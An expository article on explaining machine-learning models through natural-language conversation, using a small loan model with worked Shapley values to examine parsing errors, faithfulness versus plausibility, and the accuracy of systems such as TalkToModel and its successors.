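# Explaining machine-learning models in natural language: from a user's question to an account of the model's behaviour

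## What it means to explain a trained model in words

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A computer finds the rule by fitting it to past examples. Each input is called a feature, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age, or the number of times a word occurs in an email. The output is a prediction, such as a diagnosis or the probability that a borrower will default. Once fitted, the model is called a trained model and can make predictions for new cases.

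Older programs that reasoned from hand-written rules could report which rules they had used. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, did this for individual patients. A trained model often has no such rules, only a very large set of fitted numbers. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to give people some understanding of these models. Many of its methods produce numbers and charts. Newer work adds a conversational interface to these methods, so that a person can type "Why was this loan refused?" and get a reply in prose. The reply can read well without being true of the model.

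### A loan model small enough to check

Take a lender whose model has two features. J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not; S is 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 if not. The trained model is

approval score = 0.2 + 0.4J + 0.1S + 0.2JS

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. The last term is an interaction: it adds 0.2 only for people who have both a job and savings.

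| Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

Suppose the four combinations are equally common among applicants, so the mean score is 0.5. The applicant who wants an explanation has savings but no steady job, scored 0.3, and was refused.

The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and anyone can read the formula without special software. Real credit models are rarely so short. The toy model is useful because we can check every explanation of it, which a user of a real system cannot do.

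### Why people ask

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things that an applicant who has been refused a loan may want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. These aims call for different information. Someone contesting a decision needs to know which data the lender used, while someone planning a new application needs to know which changes would matter.

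In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a legally binding right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation. Wachter and colleagues had earlier written that the regulation contained no such right. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator used an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be an appropriate way to do this.

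In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit (*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*). The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*. However, the CFPB's published text of the underlying rule, Regulation B, still provides for a "statement of specific reasons".

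Developers want explanations so that they can catch models that are right for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the prediction depended on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Developers could not have discovered this from the accuracy figure alone, and the classifier would have failed on text from anywhere else.

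People who use explanations at work also worry about whether they are accurate. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation," one said. Nearly all wanted to ask follow-up questions, but a conversation does not by itself show how accurate an explanation is.

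### Three ways to get an answer

The traditional way to explain a model to users is through a dashboard, a point-and-click screen of charts and tables. The user picks a case and a kind of explanation, then reads the display. Users need some expertise to know which explanation to run, and a display built in advance may not cover their next question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) make both criticisms in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*.

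Their alternative, TalkToModel, is a conversational explainer. It translates the user's question into a parse, a formal command made of operations and their arguments. An operation is an explicit analysis of the trained model, such as predicting a case, changing a feature, or ranking the features by importance. The system runs the operations and puts the results into a reply. For the refused applicant, a question about getting a job would become a command to set J to 1 and recompute the score.

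A user can also skip the analysis and ask a language model for an explanation. The language model may be explaining another trained model, for instance by offering reasons why a lender's model would refuse a person with savings and no job. It may also be explaining its own answer, which is called a self-explanation. In both cases, it produces the explanation by the same process as all its other text, with no separate computation behind it. For example, "The applicant has no steady income, which lenders regard as a risk" happens to fit the toy model quite well, but a language model could produce that sentence without ever receiving the formula.

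### Faithful and plausible

Most explanations on all three routes are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has made its prediction. They may therefore misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that the field often conflates. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Systems that run operations on a model from the outside examine only its inputs and outputs, so for them faithfulness usually means describing the model's behaviour correctly.

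Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model trained further on medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The prediction depends on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment, but the model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. A physician finds this explanation sensible and accepts the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can therefore be worse than none, because without an explanation the physician might have checked the prediction.

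An explanation can also sound absurd and still describe the model accurately. To predict which pneumonia patients would die, researchers fitted a type of model whose parts a person can plot and inspect one by one. One part showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors would find that absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it was what the model had learned. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), the asthma patients in the data had all received aggressive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given asthma patients low priority.

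*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) places the fault elsewhere. On this reading, the model had correctly learned who survives with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who would survive if sent home. On both readings, the implausible explanation was useful because it exposed a mismatch that a more plausible one would have hidden. The case also shows that faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so a faithful explanation can still be a bad guide to medicine.

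Readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also caution against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it helps people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

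One way to test an explanation method against the model is to replace the model's fitted numbers with random ones. If the method's output stays the same, it explains nothing about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this result to argue that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Passing one test does not establish faithfulness in general. Nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no standard. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it must be wrong somewhere, so they would ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

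An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful to the model, as a recent experiment shows. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) compares a dashboard, TalkToModel and a plain language model on tabular data, using a faithfulness scale on which a random explanation would score 0.5. The plain language model scored highest, at 0.74, against 0.65 for TalkToModel and 0.57 for the dashboard. The experimenters then removed the feature that best matched the language model's prior expectations and retrained the model being explained. The plain language model's score fell to 0.60, TalkToModel's stayed at 0.65, and the dashboard's rose to 0.67. The language model's fluency score was 0.99 both times.

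Part of the language model's early lead most likely came from guessing well, because the trained model relied on the features that common sense would suggest until it no longer could. The scores for the other two are not high either, since 0.65 is some way below 1. All these scores are for explanations of a separate trained model. For self-explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help to predict what a language model will do.

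### The common kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour close to one case, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. In the loan model, "savings add 0.1 to the score of a person without a job" is local, and "a job adds 0.5 on average" is global. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

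A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would change the prediction. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, you were denied a loan because your income was £30,000 and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. For the refused applicant, the counterfactual is having a steady job, which would raise the score from 0.3 to 0.9. A counterfactual describes the model and requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. One decision may have several counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to give, for instance if the person cannot make it.

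An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. For the applicant with savings, the curve for the job feature runs from 0.3 to 0.9; for a person without savings, it runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Averaging such curves gives a partial dependence plot, which here runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and matches neither person's curve. Averaging can be much more misleading than this. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), which introduced ICE curves, used simulated data in which a feature pushed the outcome steeply up for about half of the cases and steeply down for the others. The average plot was nearly flat, so the feature appeared not to matter.

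Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the trained model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction and a reference, usually the average prediction.

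### The Shapley values of a refusal

SHAP begins with the average score and brings in the applicant's features one at a time, recording how the expected score changes at each step. For the applicant with savings and no job, the calculation needs four expected scores:

- With neither feature known, the expected score is the overall mean, 0.5.
- With only the lack of a job known, it is the mean of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.25.
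- With only the savings known, it is the mean of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6.
- With both known, it is the model's actual output, 0.3.

The change a feature brings depends on what is already known, because the model has an interaction term. The method therefore averages the change over every possible order.

| Order | Change due to job | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.3 − 0.25 = +0.05 |
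| Savings, then job | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.30 | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.275 | +0.075 |

The two values sum to −0.2, which is exactly 0.3 − 0.5, the applicant's score less the mean. For a model with M features the same averaging has a general formula. If v(T) is the expected score when only the features in the set T are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

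where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. With two features, each weight is one half, and the formula reduces to the table.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the values add up to the prediction; a feature missing from the input gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall. The proof supports the method, but it assumes we have already decided what "not knowing" a feature means. We could average over the feature's values among all applicants, or only among applicants who resemble this one in the features already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two options agree only when the features are independent. They are independent in the loan model, because the four combinations are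 equally common, but not in real lending data, where people with jobs are more likely to have savings.

The choice of reference matters just as much. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically an average output, but can also be the output for a baseline input chosen for the subject at hand. If we compare the applicant with a person who has neither a job nor savings and scores 0.2, the difference to divide up is now +0.1. All of it belongs to savings, and the job gets zero because neither person has one. Both sets of numbers are correct, but only the comparison with the average applicant helps explain why this one fell short. A reply that reports an attribution without its reference leaves the user to guess which comparison it makes.

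### Four premises

Suppose the applicant now asks a conversational explainer about the refusal and reads: "The main reason was the lack of a steady job. Your savings counted slightly in your favour." This explanation is correct relative to the average applicant. To be justified in believing it, the applicant has to rely on an argument with four premises.

1. The parse captures the question. If the applicant asks what the score would have been with a job, the system should set J to 1 for this applicant, which gives 0.9. A parse that selects all applicants who have jobs and averages their scores gives 0.75. That is a true figure about other people.

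2. The operation measures what it is said to measure. A number labelled "importance of a steady job" is −0.275 against the average applicant and zero against a person with neither job nor savings. If the label promises the reason for the refusal, the second calculation does not deliver it, however accurately the software carries it out.

3. The words preserve the output. A language model that turns +0.075 into "your savings were too low" has reversed the sign of a correct result. *SimXAI* (2026) has a name for success on this point, response-to-tool faithfulness: the reply keeps the information in the tool's output and adds no unsupported claims. The paper treats the faithfulness of the tool to the trained model as a different question and leaves it aside.

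4. The reader draws only supported conclusions. It would be natural to read −0.275 as the amount a steady job would have added, and so to expect a score of 0.575. The model would have given 0.9. Nor do the numbers show that people with steady jobs repay their loans. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is about mistakes of this sort, which it calls "out-of-scope" interpretations. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can answer correctly.

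A failure at any one of these four points can make the explanation misleading. The applicant sees only the final sentences, which may read equally well whether or not there was a failure.

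## Turning a question into an operation

A conversational explainer has to work out what the user is asking before it can analyse anything. If it gets this wrong, the user receives an accurate answer to a different question. TalkToModel, a system from 2022, is useful for studying this step because Slack and colleagues published its command language, training method and error rates. Later systems have replaced many of its components, but they still have to interpret the user's question.

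### One question through TalkToModel

Take a question from the system's own documentation: "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" TalkToModel translates it into this parse:

`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

The "filter" part keeps only the cases where age is above 35. The "topk 3" part returns the three features that matter most to the trained model's predictions for those cases. TalkToModel has to do some preparation for each new dataset before it can translate English into commands.

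The system first builds a grammar, a set of rules that defines every command it will accept. The grammar lists the operations, their arguments, and the ways to join them. Much of it stays the same across datasets, but the names come from the data. If a dataset has only the features age and income, no command can mention any other feature. Nobody can list every possible number in advance, so the system adds the numbers it finds in the user's question, including spelled-out ones like "thirty-five". The commands look rather like English, with few brackets or commas, because language models translate more accurately into that form.

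TalkToModel next generates its own training examples, because a new dataset doesn't come with thousands of real questions about it. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, each of which pairs a question containing blanks with a command containing the same blanks. One template covers requests to explain the predictions on data where some numeric feature is greater than some number. The system fills the blanks with names and values from the dataset, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. It then uses these pairs to fine-tune T5, a general-purpose language model from Google, to translate questions into commands.

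A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even after training, it can write a command that the software cannot run, so TalkToModel restricts which tokens it can choose at each step. After "filter age greater than", for example, the grammar permits only a number, so the system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This technique, called guided decoding, ensures that every command is grammatical.

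The software then runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten reply. For a question about importance, it also chooses among several attribution methods.

The parser reads only one question at a time, so it cannot identify who "them" refers to in a follow-up question such as "What do you predict for them?" The grammar therefore includes the operations "previous filter", which finds the last group of cases in the conversation, and "previous operation", which finds the last analysis. T5 only has to translate "them" into "previous filter", and the software finds the group. If the last filter was itself a "previous filter", the software keeps searching back until it reaches an actual condition.

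### What the commands can express

These are the main operations, with questions about the loan model that could call for them.

| Operation | What it does | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| filter | Selects the cases that meet a condition | "What about people with savings?" |
| change | Sets, raises or lowers a feature | "What if I had a steady job?" |
| predict, likelihood | Return predictions or their probabilities | "Would I get the loan?" |
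| explain, topk, important | Score all features, list the top few, or rank one | "How important are savings?" |
| cfe | Finds counterfactual explanations | "What would get me approved?" |
| interaction | Measures how features work together | "Do savings count for more if I have a job?" |
| mistakes, score | Describe the model's errors, or measure its accuracy | "Who does the model get wrong?" |
| previous filter, previous operation | Recover context from the conversation | "What about them?" |

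Users can combine these, which is why TalkToModel has a grammar instead of a fixed list of question types. A question about how lower glucose would affect the predictions for men over twenty needs two conditions (male and over twenty), a change to glucose, and a prediction. A list with an entry for every combination, and for every number a user might mention, would be too long to write.

Slack and colleagues checked the grammar's coverage against a question bank that Liao, Gruen and Miller had compiled from interviews with AI product designers. The bank contains 31 core questions about a model's data, its accuracy, the reasons for its predictions and what would change them, not counting questions about the social setting, such as what results other people have had with the system. The TalkToModel grammar could express 30 of the 31.

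This shows that a suitable command exists for nearly every question in the bank, but not that the parser would find it, since the researchers wrote these parses themselves. They also judged whether each command answered its question, and some of the matches are loose. For example, when a user asks whether the model uses a given feature at all, the command returns the feature's importance rank, but even an unused feature has a rank. If we deleted savings from the loan formula, savings would still rank second of two.

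Two other questions in the bank are about the situations where the system is likely to be wrong and the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Both translate into the same command, which describes groups of cases with many errors. But someone asking about kinds of mistake may want to know whether the model more often refuses good borrowers or approves bad ones.

### How often the parse is right

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 question–parse pairs for each of three datasets: German credit (loan applicants), COMPAS (defendants and whether they reoffend), and a diabetes dataset. Crowd workers rephrased each question eight times. Other workers rated how well the new versions kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings, which left between 146 and 201 pairs per dataset. They counted a parse as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

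| Dataset | All questions | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations | Correct on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% | 33 of 74 |
| COMPAS | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% | 7 of 29 |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% | 22 of 43 |

These results are for T5 Large, the best parser overall. The researchers also tried GPT-J, a bigger language model, with a few example pairs in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. It never got above 45% on any dataset. Reusing the command from the most similar training question never got above 22%.

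Accuracy fell sharply on new combinations in all three datasets. The test sets for these combinations are small, so a few more questions could change the COMPAS figure considerably. A smaller version of T5 also did slightly better on the German data (48.6%). Writing more templates might not have solved the problem. When the researchers retrained a parser on growing shares of the templates, its accuracy on familiar combinations kept rising, but the gains on new ones seemed to level off.

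Later parsers have improved on these figures, but they still help interpret a much better result from the same paper. Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 utterances in the user study, and these were generally requests for elaboration such as "more description". That is a failure rate of about 0.6%, against 23% to 37% in the parsing test.

The two rates differ because they count different things. If the parser picks the wrong feature, the user still gets a reply, so a count of unresolved utterances would presumably miss the error. The questions were also easier in the user study, where participants worked through a short list about one dataset, while the parsing test was meant to exercise every operation.

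Participants could also try again. Each of the 58 participants answered five questions with TalkToModel, so a thousand utterances is more than three per question. Some were probably follow-ups or second attempts.

Exact match is stricter than a user would be, because it counts a command as wrong if it differs from the reference, even if both would return the same result. The parser probably misled people at a rate between the two figures.

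### A valid command for the wrong question

Guided decoding guarantees a valid command, which can hide the fact that the parser misinterpreted the question. The software runs the command and gives the user a confident reply. Without guided decoding, the parser might have written something the software could not run, and the user would have seen an error message.

*SimXAI* gives an example of TalkToModel misinterpreting a follow-up question. A user asks of a patient, "What if the glucose was 50?", and learns that the model would still predict no diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the patient's body mass index to 105, and replies that the patient is likely to have diabetes. If it had changed the glucose level to 105, as the user meant, the prediction would still have been no diabetes.

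The grammar allows that command because body mass index is a feature in the dataset and 105 is a number in the question. It accepts any number from the question as a value for any numeric feature, even a body mass index that hardly any living person has.

A question the grammar cannot express carries a similar risk. Suppose the refused applicant asks whether their postcode counted against them. The loan model has no such feature, so the correct answer is no. But the only features a command can include are the job and the savings. Unless the parser has learned to recognise such questions, it will turn this one into a command about something else.

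### Several answers to "How important are savings?"

Some questions would be hard even for a perfect parser, because their words fit more than one operation. For example, the refused applicant, who has savings but no steady job and scored 0.3, might ask, "How important are savings?"

| What the applicant might mean | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much did my savings contribute to my score, relative to the average applicant? | Shapley value for this applicant | +0.075 |
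| How much lower would my score be without them? | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.10 |
| How much do savings matter across all applicants? | Average size of the Shapley values | 0.10 |
| How much do savings add for people with a steady job? | 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.30 |

The third row averages the size of the Shapley value of savings over all four kinds of applicant. The value is +0.075 or −0.075 for people without a job, depending on whether they have savings, and +0.125 or −0.125 for people with one. The average size is 0.10, ignoring signs, which matches the second row only by coincidence. If the loan formula had no interaction term, the average would be 0.05, but the applicant would still lose 0.10 by having no savings.

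All four answers are correct, and the largest is four times the smallest. None of them shows that savings never change the decision. Applicants reach the lender's threshold of 0.5 if and only if they have a job. An applicant wondering whether to save up before reapplying may need to know this more than any of the numbers. TalkToModel's "important" operation would give another kind of answer, ranking savings second of the two features.

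Most applicants could not say which of these they meant, because they do not know the alternatives exist. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the term "selection problem" for the gap between a person's uncertainty, expressed in everyday words, and the explanation technique that would resolve it. A dashboard leaves this choice of technique to the user, but a conversational explainer makes it for them, so they may never learn there was a choice. Accuracy tests do not detect the problem either, because the reference parse contains only the reading its author had in mind.

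One remedy is for the reply to state the question it answers, as TalkToModel's replies do to some extent. When a user in a sample conversation asks how important body mass index is for patients over thirty, the reply names the group, gives an average rank of 2.86, and explains that rank 1 is the most important of eight features. The reply in the glucose example also states the values it used, 50 for glucose and 105 for body mass index, so an attentive user could spot the mistake.

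The same approach would help the loan applicant. "Savings have an importance of 0.10" could mean several things, including an average over all applicants. The applicant is unlikely to read "Without your savings, your score would have been 0.2 instead of 0.3" as an average.

When the system restates the question, users can most easily catch a wrong person, feature or value, because they know which ones they had in mind. They are less likely to catch a wrong measure. A user who has never heard of feature attribution may accept "compared with the average applicant" without realising that another comparison would have given another number. Users who read only the result won't catch either kind of error. The system could instead ask users what they mean before it runs anything, but this would make the conversation longer.

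### Parsers for text models

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that process text, such as a hate-speech detector, whose features are the words of a message. One small language model identifies the operation and another picks out its arguments. If several operations get high scores, or a necessary argument is missing, the system asks the user to clarify, for example by specifying which message they want a counterfactual for. This catches only the cases in which the parser's scores show some doubt, so when the parser is confident but wrong, the system acts on the mistake.

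InterroLang's parser reached 79% to 84% exact match, depending on the task. The test questions came from people who had used the system in a study, so they are more realistic than reworded templates, although the users were students of computer science and computational linguistics. Feldhus and colleagues still considered recognizing users' intentions "far from being solved".

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses the same language model to perform the task, explain its own answers, and parse the user's questions about them. The paper compares two parsing methods, guided decoding and a two-step method. In the two-step method, the model first selects one operation from a list of all those available. A second prompt then gives it examples of that operation, and it supplies the arguments. No grammar restricts the output, so the software afterwards matches it to the nearest operation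 and removes any case number that did not appear in the question.

With the same 70-billion-parameter language model, guided decoding scored 67.23% and the two-step method 88.24%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction, because the prompts also differed. The prompt for guided decoding contained the 20 examples most similar to the question, which might not include the right operation. But the result confirms that grammatical output can often be wrong, since about a third of the restricted parses failed to match the reference.

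The same group then built a larger test, *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), with 1,179 questions and their parses. The questions cover 31 operations, while earlier systems had at most 24. This time guided decoding beat the two-step method for four of the seven language models tested, tied for two and lost for one. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, guided decoding scored 83.19% and the two-step method scored 68.14%.

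The researchers then added a check to the two-step method. The check compares each parse with a template for its operation and with the user's question, and it raised Llama 3's score to 93.81%, the best result in the study. Checking the form of a command is worthwhile, but it seems to work best when the language model has first seen the full range of operations.

Questions with several arguments remained difficult. In the error analysis, no combination of model and method correctly parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!", in which the first 3 is the number of features and the second identifies a case. Guided decoding also tended to specify an attribution method, such as LIME, when the user had not asked for one. The resulting command is valid but runs a different analysis from the default.

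The 93.81% is far above TalkToModel's scores, but the two tests are not equally hard. CoXQL leaves out questions that combine several operations, which TalkToModel handled worst. CoXQL is also only in English.

*Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (2025) extends it to five languages and adds a second dataset, Compass, for cases that users type in. Many conversational explainers can discuss only cases already stored in a dataset, so an applicant may be unable to ask about someone in a slightly different position.

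### Language models that choose among tools

More recent systems mostly do without a special grammar. The developer describes each operation in a few lines that give its name, arguments and return value. A language model receives these descriptions and the conversation, then writes a call to one of the operations, which the software runs. This is known as tool calling. *Explanation Navigator* uses it to have the language model interpret the question and select an operation, while ordinary code computes the explanation from the trained model, so the language model has less opportunity to invent numbers.

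Tool calling removes the need to generate thousands of training pairs for each dataset. It also handles context more flexibly, because the language model can use the earlier conversation. In *SimXAI*, if a call lacks an argument, the system searches the conversation for it and asks the user if the search fails. With this layer in place of TalkToModel's own, "What if it was 105?" correctly changed the glucose level. In a user study that kept TalkToModel's operations and replaced only the conversational layer, people answered more questions correctly. This suggests that misunderstood questions had considerably reduced their accuracy, although the new layer also changed the wording of the replies, which may have helped.

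The newest accuracy figures for tool choice come from the same paper, published in October 2026. Its 11 functions are based on the question bank of Liao and colleagues.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct function chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Whole dialogues about sentiment analysis | 40 | 92.5% |
| Whole dialogues about heart rate | 31 | 96% |

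The scores rise with the length of the conversation. The added context may help, as the paper suggests, but the sets also contain different questions, and the conversational ones are very small. A language model wrote the whole dialogues, and five members of the research group rated their realism at an average of 3.75 out of 5.

A more serious limitation is that these scores assess only the choice of function, not its arguments. TalkToModel's reply about a body mass index of 105 would have been scored as correct, since a "what if" function was the right choice. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the exact-match scores of earlier systems.

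Choosing one of 11 functions is also easier than composing a command, but the language model still sent about one in seven single questions to the wrong function. It had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might well do better. None of the 11 functions takes a group of cases as input, so the question about people older than thirty-five would have no matching function until a developer added one.

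Tool calling also introduces a new error, in which the language model fails to call a tool when it needs one. In *SimXAI*, the language model first decides whether a question needs a function and, if not, answers from what it learned in training. That is reasonable for "What does SHAP mean?", but an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" would get a plausible reply with no analysis behind it. Such a reply appears in the same chat window and in much the same style as replies based on an analysis, so the applicant can tell them apart only if the interface shows which functions ran.

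*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plans a sequence of tools and shows the plan to the user before anything runs. The user can add, remove or reorder the steps, and so can correct a misreading of the question before it produces a misleading answer.

According to Vanbrabant and colleagues, a single planner was too error-prone, choosing too many tools, too few, or irrelevant ones. ECHO therefore asks for three plans and merges them. In one example, a user asks why a man called Bob is at risk of heart disease. All three plans came with a plausible justification, but only one would have led to a correct answer. The merged plan happened to match that one. To catch a bad plan, a user would have to know what each tool does, but conversational explainers are supposed to make that kind of expertise unnecessary.

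The evidence for ECHO consists of case studies, without accuracy figures or a user study. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct plan can produce a wrong answer, and suggest that the language model can try again until the user is satisfied. *SimXAI* objects that almost any plausible answer is likely to satisfy the user. If the system told the loan applicant that savings never affect the lender's decision, many people in that position would assume it had made a mistake and ask it to try again, even if the answer was correct.

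## Whether the operation measures what the model does

Even if the parser understands the question and the software runs the operation the user had in mind, the answer can mislead when the operation does not measure what its name suggests. There is little doubt about what a prediction is, because the software only has to run the model and report the output. But somebody has to define "importance" before the software can measure it.

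### Reporting outputs and summarising them

Predicting a case, or changing a feature and predicting again, reports the model's outputs directly. For example, anyone who runs the loan model for the refused applicant with J set to 1 will get 0.9. Counting errors also reports the model's outputs directly, although the count depends on which answers the dataset records as correct.

These operations also work for groups. In a sample conversation that Slack and colleagues published, a user asks what the diabetes model predicts for patients over thirty, and what it would predict if their body mass index increased by 10. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The new predictions are what the model outputs, although they may be medically worthless because some of the altered patients may be unlike anyone in the data.

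Feature importance, interactions and error patterns summarise many outputs in a few numbers or rules, and the result depends on the method. For example, we could say the interaction in the loan formula is 0.2, the size of its last term. Functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a model into separate effects, instead measures how far a score differs from what the two features' separate effects would predict. For the refused applicant this is 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.05, using the four expected scores from the SHAP calculation. Both figures are valid measures of the interaction. TalkToModel uses a third, derived from partial dependence.

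A summary can also rest on very few cases. Later in the sample conversation, the user asks what types of patients the model typically gets wrong. TalkToModel answers by fitting a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. The tree finds these groups among the patients over thirty:

| Group | Model wrong |
|---|---|
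| Body mass index above 26.95, glucose up to 125, and a condition on family history | 33 of 53 (62.3%) |
| Body mass index above 26.95, glucose above 125, age above 57.5 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Body mass index up to 26.95, glucose above 180.5 | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The counts are exact, but they are weak evidence of what the model "typically" does. With two errors in two cases, an exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 16% to 100%. Even this interval overstates the evidence, because the tree searches for groups with many errors and will find some small ones by chance. A deeper or shallower tree would also have produced different groups. TalkToModel's reply does give the number of cases, so a careful reader can give the 100% error rate less weight.

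### How TalkToModel chooses an attribution

When a user asks about importance without naming a method, TalkToModel calculates five attributions and keeps the one it scores as most faithful. One comes from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, and the other four come from LIME with kernel widths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The kernel width controls how quickly LIME's altered copies lose weight as they get further from the original case.

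The scoring assumes that if an attribution has found the most important features, disturbing those features should change the prediction a lot. The system therefore adds small random noise to the top-ranked feature, measures how far the prediction moves, and averages over 10,000 repetitions. It does the same for the top two features together, then the top three, and so on up to half of all the features. The attribution's score is the sum of these averages:

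Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Faith(φ, f, x, K) = Σₖ Fudge(f, x, mₖ), for k = 1 to K

f is the trained model, x is the case, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones that determines which features receive noise, and mₖ selects the k features with the largest absolute values in the attribution φ. Noise can't be added to a category, so the system replaces a categorical value 30% of the time with one drawn at random from the dataset. If two attributions score within 0.01 of each other, the system chooses the more stable one, whose ranking changes less when the case changes slightly.

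The loan features can only be 0 or 1, so in this toy version we flip them instead of adding noise. Flipping the refused applicant's job moves the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6. Flipping savings moves it to 0.2, a change of 0.1. The test counts only the top-ranked half of the features, which here is one feature. An attribution that ranks the job first therefore gets 0.6, which is correctly higher than the 0.1 for one that ranks savings first.

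However, it cannot distinguish between the following attributions, which all rank the job first. The LIME figures come from fitting a linear model directly to J and S.

| Attribution | Job | Savings | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| SHAP, against the average applicant | −0.275 | +0.075 | 0.6 |

LIME's value for job is positive because having a job raises the score, while SHAP's is negative because this applicant's lack of a job lowered the score relative to the average. Both values are correct, but a user who sees either one without an explanation could easily misread it.

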